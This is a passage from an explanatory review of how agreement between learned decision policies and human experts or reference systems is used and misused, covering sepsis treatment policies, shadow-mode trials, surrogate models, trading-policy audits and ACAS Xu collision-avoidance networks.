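Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, they trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, it recommended whether to start vasopressin. They tested it on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

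| | Clinicians | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when clinicians' decisions matched the policy's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This analysis is better than the AI Clinician's plot because it adjusts for recorded differences in severity and treatment as they change over time. However, the lower odds of death when clinicians agreed with the policy still don't show that patients would do better under it.

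The policy recommended vasopressin for nearly three times as many patients as received it. Even among the 2,362 patients for whom both the policy and the clinicians chose it, only 14% started it in the recommended hour. The records therefore contain few cases in which clinicians followed the policy's recommendations in full.

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested how easily an unrecorded factor could explain the result. The factor would need to change both the chance of following the policy and the chance of dying by about 46%, which seems possible for something as important as how quickly doctors controlled the source of the infection. The association was also no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or weighted each part of the reward equally. However, the team found no false associations in two tests designed to expose them.

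Others noticed that the apparent benefit was unusually large. *ABC’S of AI* compares it with randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which together gave a relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The review *Transforming sepsis management* wrongly calls the vasopressin study a prospective trial, though Kalimouttou and colleagues list the lack of prospective testing as its first limitation.

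In October 2026, a randomised trial called VASSPR reported results on a closely related question. Its protocol, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that switched between two strategies. One recommended vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the other once it reached 0.4. The trial enrolled 3,959 patients, according to HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026). Within 28 days, 31.8% died under the early strategy and 33.0% under the late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

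VASSPR gives little reason to expect a large benefit from starting vasopressin earlier and more often alone, which is the most visible way Kalimouttou and colleagues' policy departs from usual care. The trial didn't test the policy itself, which depends on much more than the dose of other drugs. It also doesn't rule out a small benefit from starting early, since a difference of up to about three points either way could arise by chance. Among the patients whose care was most likely to differ, 68.0% received vasopressin under the early strategy and 42.7% under the late one, so many received the same treatment either way.

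The AI Clinician's general advice, to give less fluid and more vasopressor, also resembles a strategy tested in the CLOVERS trial. The trial randomly assigned 1,563 adults at 60 American medical centres to that strategy or to one with more fluid. Newswise's *Study Comparing Early Interventions for Sepsis Shows Patients Have Identical Outcomes* reports that survival was nearly identical. A policy that tailors doses to each patient could still do better than either fixed strategy, but the trial makes it hard to believe the estimate that the AI Clinician would halve mortality.

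### Silent-mode trials

Running a policy in silent mode, also known as shadow mode, is a safe step between studying old records and treating patients. The policy receives live data and makes recommendations, but the doctors on duty don't see them.

The AI Clinician's developers planned such a study, called XP1, in four intensive care units run by two NHS trusts. According to Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, the aim was to confirm that the software worked reliably in real time. Off-duty doctors reviewed batches of patient data, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. In the next study, XP2, the system was to run on bedside computers. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* lists a planned enrolment of 64 and a completion date of June 2023, but it was last updated in February 2023 and the study's status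 is unknown.

In silent mode, a policy can use only the data that has arrived by the time of the decision. The old records used for the original AI Clinician gave the policy some laboratory results that would not have reached doctors in time. Silent mode also records each recommendation before anyone knows the outcome, so developers can't adjust the policy to suit the outcome.

In a silent-mode trial, clinicians still choose every dose, so the outcomes are those of their treatment. The trial can measure how often the policy agrees with clinicians and whether patients did better when it agreed, but severity of illness can distort the comparison of outcomes just as it does in old records. Finding out whether patients would do better under the policy requires letting its recommendations affect their care, ideally in a randomised trial.

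Asking off-duty doctors to judge the recommendations adds an expert opinion but doesn't show how patients would fare under them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that a system meant to improve on current care must sometimes recommend something doctors wouldn't have done. The doctors then have to tell an improvement from a dangerous mistake, possibly without any explanation from the system.

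### Sudden deterioration

Mishandling a sudden collapse in blood pressure barely lowers a policy's average agreement score, as with the critical steps in the earlier two-policy example. Suppose each patient's record covers 18 four-hour steps, and 5% of patients have one collapse that falls within a single step. A policy that mishandled every collapse would lose only about 0.3 percentage points of agreement.

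Long steps can also hide the collapse altogether. If a patient's pressure is 75 mmHg for three hours and 45 for one, the four-hour average is 67.5, which is above the usual target. The AI Clinician averaged repeated measurements within a step but used the highest vasopressor dose. In the data, the patient would appear to have acceptable pressure while receiving a large dose. Jeter and colleagues warned that a policy could learn from such records to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise between the available data and the need to capture acute changes.

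Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the policy with one-hour steps and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period while the policy recommended no treatment. The developers objected that the model was different from theirs and that the example was a single, hand-picked patient whose real doctors had also tolerated very low pressure. One patient can't show how often the fault occurs, but the case does show that a policy with a high estimated return can still recommend no treatment when a patient is in a dangerous state.

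Gottesman and colleagues found a related problem with the most severely ill patients, for whom learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had no examples of what happened without treatment, so its estimates allowed that a rarely tried option might work better. The AI Clinician's developers guarded against this by excluding transitions that appeared fewer than five times, though that may also have removed some rare forms of sudden decline.

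Adding a penalty for deterioration doesn't necessarily make an evaluation more reliable. In a study of 44,894 stroke patients, Rhee (*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, 2026) first estimated that a learned policy would improve on physicians by 0.0069 on the study's reward scale. Penalising early neurological deterioration raised the estimate to 0.0101 and made it look far more certain (p = 0.0002). Rhee then subtracted the outcome and deterioration risk predicted from each patient's condition on arrival, and the estimate fell to 0.0025, indistinguishable from zero. Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also have removed up to about a quarter of any real benefit, which is too little to explain the whole fall.

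Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, which partly corrects for how rarely a treatment is given. If doctors give a drug to 2% of patients, a system that never recommends the drug will agree with them 98% of the time but have a kappa of zero. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* calculates kappa separately for each treatment. For drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, the four AI systems scored between 0.19 and 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. Separate scores would reveal a system that never recommended an emergency treatment, but kappa still doesn't measure the harm each disagreement would cause.

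Testing dangerous situations separately keeps an average from hiding them. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* defined five scenarios involving decisions that were likely to be unsafe and compared how the AI Clinician and human clinicians handled them. It also counted how often each would have broken safety rules written by intensive care experts, and changed the reward used in training to make the policy safer. Like Cowling's proposed test for a robot arm that never starts, this approach can find only the failures that someone has thought to look for.

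## Agreement in audits of deployed decision systems

In an audit, the operator, a customer or a regulator examines a finished system. The auditor can run the system or read its logs but doesn't retrain it. Auditors use agreement to answer at least four questions, most of which compare the system with something other than a human expert.

| Question | Whose actions the auditor compares |
|---|---|
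| Does a readable model describe the system? | the model's and the system's |
| Does a new version behave like the old one? | the two versions' |
| Does the system depart from a better rule? | the system's and the rule's |
| Which cases deserve a closer look? | the system's and those of people doing the same job |

Suppose the operator of a car's emergency-braking system reports that an update left 99.7% of 2 million logged decisions unchanged. The auditor has to examine the other 6,000, because the percentage doesn't show whether the new version brakes a little earlier in those cases or fails to brake at all.

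### Readable copies of opaque policies

A surrogate is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate a complex policy so that people can inspect it. VIPER's decision trees are one example. Regulation creates part of the demand for surrogates. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to cover its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

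The usual test of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of states in which it takes the same action as the original policy. This is the match rate with the original policy as the expert.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) measured both fidelity and return. They trained neural networks with three standard algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) to play two Atari games and LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land softly between two flags. They then fitted three kinds of surrogate to each network's recorded states and actions. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state to choose an action. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the state's features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds it.

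The table gives each surrogate's return on LunarLander as a percentage of the original network's.

| Network trained with | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because the action numbers are only labels. Action 0 does nothing, 1 fires the left engine and 2 fires the main engine, so a model that averages doing nothing and firing the main engine will fire the left one.

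With the DQN network, fidelity ranked the two better surrogates in the wrong order. The tree matched the network in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, but the tree earned less than half the network's return and logistic regression earned nearly twice that return. By the performance difference lemma, with the network as the expert, the tree's disagreements lowered return on balance, while logistic regression's raised it. These ratios may exaggerate the contrast, since a small return is easy to double and Qian and colleagues describe this network as one of the weaker ones.

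In both Atari games, the A2C network took the same action at every step, so any surrogate that always predicted that action would have perfect fidelity. A fidelity score therefore means little without a baseline, such as the score for always predicting the policy's most common action.

### Describing a policy or replacing it

Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one, which makes sense if the surrogate will replace the network. But if the network will keep making the decisions and the surrogate only describes it, a return of 198.4% is a bad sign, because the surrogate lands better by doing things the network doesn't do.

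Suppose a network controlling a lander fires the wrong engine and crashes whenever the lander descends fast while tilted to the left. A surrogate too simple to learn this exception might land safely every time. An auditor who read the surrogate's rules would not find the error that makes the network crash.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues extract small sets of rules from policies with continuous actions, to serve as surrogates for those policies. They want the ratio of the surrogate's return to the original's to be close to 1. A ratio far from 1 in either direction shows that the two behave differently in ways that affect the outcome, but a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't show that they behave alike, because the surrogate could do better in some situations and worse in others.

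Judging a surrogate by a low return can also be a little unfair, because the surrogate could describe the original's normal behaviour accurately and still crash after drifting into states the original never visits. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that a lower action error didn't always mean a higher return, which they attribute to small deviations compounding in this way.

When the goal is to describe the original policy, the right measure is fidelity on the states that policy visits, but an average over those states can hide low fidelity in the ones that matter. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues point out that policies visit some regions far more often than others. To keep the common regions from dominating their training data, they group similar states into clusters and sample the clusters equally. An auditor could use the same clustering to report fidelity separately for each cluster.

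Auditors can also use a surrogate to choose where to test the original network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues take a rule from the surrogate, mirror it (so that a response to leaning left becomes a response to leaning right) and let it override the network in the matching states. If the return rises, they have found a weakness in the network. The evidence comes from running the system, so the test works even if the surrogate describes the network poorly.

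Fidelity can be nearly useless for telling good surrogates from bad ones in harder tasks. Liu, Chen and Tan (*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) extracted readable models from well-trained agents that play battles in the video game StarCraft II. They argue that existing methods such as VIPER sacrifice fidelity for reward, and their own method penalizes departures from the original agent. These are their results for battles with eight soldiers on each side, averaged over ten training runs.

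| Surrogate | Fidelity | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER, tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| DAgger, tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Their method, support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| Their method, nearest neighbours | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Their method, tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |

The rank correlation between fidelity and win rate is 0.6, but the first three surrogates have win rates ranging from almost zero to nearly 80%, even though their fidelity scores are within half a percentage point of each other. With three soldiers on each side, fidelity varied much more, from 66.0% to 92.3%, and the surrogates with the highest fidelity also won most often.

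People may also trust a surrogate because they can follow it. Qian and colleagues asked 50 participants to work out which action a decision tree would take in four situations and to rate their trust in it. This tests whether people can read the tree, but they could read it correctly even if it described the system inaccurately.

### Similar rules, different actions

Rules extracted from two policies can look alike even when the policies act differently. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight networks separately to balance a pole on a cart. Liu divided the possible states into 256 coarse groups and recorded a rule for each group in which a network usually took the same action. Two of the networks had rules for 77 of the same groups, and the action was the same in all 77. These shared rules made up 58% of all the distinct rules from the two networks.

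On 10,000 fresh states, the two networks chose the same action only 51.38% of the time. Always guessing the more common action for each network's set of states would have been right 51.32% of the time. One network kept the pole up for the full 500 steps, while the other averaged 131. The coarse grouping may explain some of the mismatch, and Liu acknowledges that it could affect all the results.

Liu concludes that auditors should test several properties separately, including whether the log is intact, how many states the rules cover and whether two policies act alike. For example, an auditor can use an intact log to prove that a system braked at 10:42, but not that it should have braked.

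### Auditing a trader that doesn't trade

Whether a system's departure from a better policy is a mistake can depend on what the system does next. In *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited trading policies that often kept their position when an optimal reference policy would have traded. Keeping a position can be sensible because every trade costs money.

The simulated market has a hidden signal that helps predict the next price movement. A policy can bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out, and it pays a fee whenever it changes position. It observes only a noisy reading of the current signal, while the reference policy combines the whole history of observations. The researchers trained 50 policies and audited each in four stages.

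1. In the states the policy visits, they added up the advantage it missed by almost certainly standing still where the reference would trade. They flagged a policy if it missed more than 10% of the available advantage. This caught 49 of the 50.
2. They averaged the reference's Q-values over all the histories that look identical to the policy, so that they no longer blamed it for information it didn't have. The number flagged fell to 38.
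3. They changed a single decision to the recommended trade and then let the existing policy resume. In the situations that made up 99.3% of the missed advantage in those 38 policies, the trade now did worse than standing still.
4. They let a rule based on the averaged values make every decision. The reward after costs rose for all 50 policies, by an average of 0.245 per step.

Stages 3 and 4 can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other, as an invented example shows. Suppose a signal promises a gain of 1 per step for ten steps, and each trade costs 2. Buying, holding for ten steps and selling earns 10 − 4 = 6. If the existing policy takes over after the purchase and sells one step later, the result is 1 − 4 = −3. A policy could also spoil a good purchase by holding it long after the signal had reversed.

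An auditor therefore has to know what the operator plans to do with the findings. If a supervisor will occasionally correct a trade and then hand back control, stage 3 is the relevant test, and nearly all of the reference's recommended corrections would do harm. If the operator is considering replacing the policy, stage 4 is the relevant test.

Zeng and colleagues also tried a rule that chose the best action assuming the existing policy would resume afterward. It improved all 50 policies too, but by only 0.024, a tenth as much. Another rule used the same values for every policy instead of fitting them to the states each one visits. It raised the average reward by 0.200 but improved only 39 policies, so replacing a policy with a rule from a better reference isn't guaranteed to help.

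Counting the policies that fail an audit can mislead in the same way as counting disagreements. When Zeng and colleagues gave the policies their last eight observations instead of one, the number flagged in stage 1 fell from 49 to 38, but the average missed advantage stayed about the same (0.243 and 0.252). Giving them a running estimate based on all past observations reduced both, to 23 policies and 0.127.

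The team then tested a hand-written rule on historical Bitcoin prices. When a policy was more than 90% likely to keep its position and there was strong buying or selling pressure, the rule took a position in the direction of the pressure and held it for an hour. The team chose the settings using 2024 data and tested them on 2025 data. Daily reward after costs rose by an average of 135 basis points (hundredths of a percent), and 46 of the 50 policies improved.

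The rule was meant to correct inaction, but the gain came from trading less. Trading costs fell by about 139 basis points a day and earnings before costs fell by about 4, for a net gain of about 135. At 1.5 basis points per unit traded, the fall in costs means roughly 92 fewer units a day. An auditor who saw only the net gain might conclude that the policies had been trading too little. Not trading at all would have earned zero, and the study doesn't show that the improved policies earned more.

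### Copying a collision-avoidance table

In aircraft collision avoidance, the reference is a complete table, so auditors can compare a copy with it entry by entry. ACAS X, a system under development, advises an aircraft on how to avoid another one nearby. Its designers calculated a Q-value for every advisory in a huge number of states, and the system issues the advisory with the highest Q-value. ACAS Xu, the version for horizontal turns by unmanned aircraft, has five advisories: a gentle or sharp turn in either direction, and no turn.

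The table is too big for onboard computers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put even a heavily reduced version at more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight-management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. So engineers trained neural networks to imitate the table. According to *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), 45 small networks needed 2.4 megabytes.

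A network that usually matches the table could still be dangerous if the few exceptions include turns towards the other aircraft. Researchers have therefore searched for dangerous exceptions directly. A tool called Reluplex can prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in some range. Christensen and colleagues report that its developers applied it to ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, but that the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes the simpler method of rounding the inputs to a finite grid and running the network on every grid point.

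Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, object that most such proofs cover one decision at a time. One property, for example, says that the network must command a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy this and still turn too late, or turn back a second afterwards. They therefore worked backwards from the collisions:

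1. Take all the states in which the two aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and divide them into small sets.
2. For each set, calculate which states one second earlier could have led there under each possible command.
3. Keep only the states in which the networks, given rounded inputs, would have issued that command.
4. Repeat until there are no earlier states left, or until the aircraft are more than ten nautical miles apart. In the second case, there is a path from a safe start to a near collision.

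When the search found such a path, Bak and Tran made the rounding finer until they found cases where the networks failed even without it. They had assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command and an intruder that flies in a straight line, so the networks failed under easier conditions than a real aircraft would face. With stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded version safe.

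Unlike random testing, this kind of search can find a collision no matter how rare it is. It doesn't estimate how often the collision would happen. It also doesn't show where the fault began, because Bak and Tran ran the networks, and some of the networks' errors may have come from the table.

Christensen and colleagues compare the network with every entry in the table and store the entries it gets wrong in a small separate table, called a safety net. The system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. In the best designs, the network alone matches at least 97% of the entries, and the combined system matches all of them. For horizontal advisories, the combined system takes up nearly a thousand times less space than the full table.

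With a safety net, the network's match rate affects how much memory the system needs but not which advisory it gives. This guarantee covers only the points on the grid, not the states between them, and any fault in the original table remains in the copy. The team also used simplified, open-source versions of the system, and the full versions have up to 10,000 times as many states.

The method suits aviation because, according to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants evidence that a learned model behaves reliably across its whole operating range, including unusual cases. They say that testing a sample of inputs can't provide this evidence.

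### Silent planners in cars

Nobody has a complete table of correct driving decisions, so vehicle developers compare their software with drivers. In shadow mode, driving software runs in a customer's car and makes decisions without controlling the car. When Tesla announced the feature in 2016, it aimed to record the software's false alarms and missed dangers and to assess, after an accident, whether Autopilot would have prevented or caused it, according to Ubergizmo's *tesla autopilot mode runs in shadow mode* (2016). In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla says it compares the silent features with its existing driver-assistance system and with how people drive, and that it has billions of miles of data.

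Shadow mode is an open-loop test on live data, much like the silent-mode trials of treatment policies. It can show whether the software handles real cameras, weather and delays, but not what would happen after the software made a mistake.

One of Tesla's two questions about accidents is therefore easier to answer than the other. At the 2013 death rate for American roads, a billion miles of human driving would include about 11 deaths, along with many lesser crashes. If the software called for braking two seconds before one of those crashes, that is fairly good evidence that it would have helped. Crashes that only the software would cause never appear in the log. The closest evidence of them is a dangerous proposal that the driver didn't carry out, such as a lane change into an occupied lane.

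Even false alarms are hard to count. If the software would have braked but the driver didn't and nothing happened, the software may have been wrong or the driver may have been lucky.

In *COR-MP* (2024), a planner in a real car proposed lane changes on a five-lane motorway, and the developers compared them with the driver's. One of the planner's modes is meant to decide as an ordinary person would, and agreement with the driver is a fair test of that. To judge safety without assuming the driver was right, the developers also looked at how far the car would have stayed from other vehicles under the planner's proposals.

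Regulators may treat shadow driving differently from autonomous driving. Tesla wrote in its letter that cars in shadow mode are not autonomous vehicles, and that nobody has driven them in autonomous mode as California law defines it. By Tesla's own account, the billions of miles are therefore not autonomous testing. Teslarati presented shadow-mode data as a way to convince regulators that full self-driving was safe, but it was predicting what regulators would need and did not report that they had accepted such data.

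Shadow mode is easier to justify as a way to choose which cases people should review. Suppose a fleet records 20,000 disagreements a day, 20 of them dangerous, and a team has time to review 200. A random 200 would include 0.2 dangerous cases on average. If the team instead picks the 200 in which the software's planned path comes closest to another road user, and these include half the dangerous cases, it will see ten. A rough estimate of how dangerous each case is will do, because the reviewers make the final judgement. They should also review some cases in which the driver and the software agreed, since both may have missed the same cyclist.

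### What an auditor could require

An operator who reports an agreement score could reasonably have to supply the following as well:

- The decision that the score is meant to support, and whose states it covers.
- The score that a model would get by always predicting the most common action.
- Agreement for each action and each kind of situation, with the number of cases.
- A list of the disagreements in critical states, which the auditor should define before seeing the results. Each needs an estimated cost and a note of who is assumed to act afterwards.
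- The returns and failure counts of both systems when each is in control, including how many episodes they ran.
- For any proposed correction, the results of applying it once and of applying it throughout, compared with doing nothing. The operator should also show where any gain comes from.
- What the system does about known exceptions, such as storing the right answers or handing over to a person.

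The braking update shows how much these figures can matter. Suppose the old version braked in 2,000 of the 2 million logged decisions. A system that never braked would then have matched it 99.9% of the time, more than the new version's 99.7%. The 6,000 changes consist of 5,950 cases in which only the new version brakes and 50 in which only the old one does. When the auditor asks for simulations starting from those 50 states, the old version crashes in 2 and the new version in 9.
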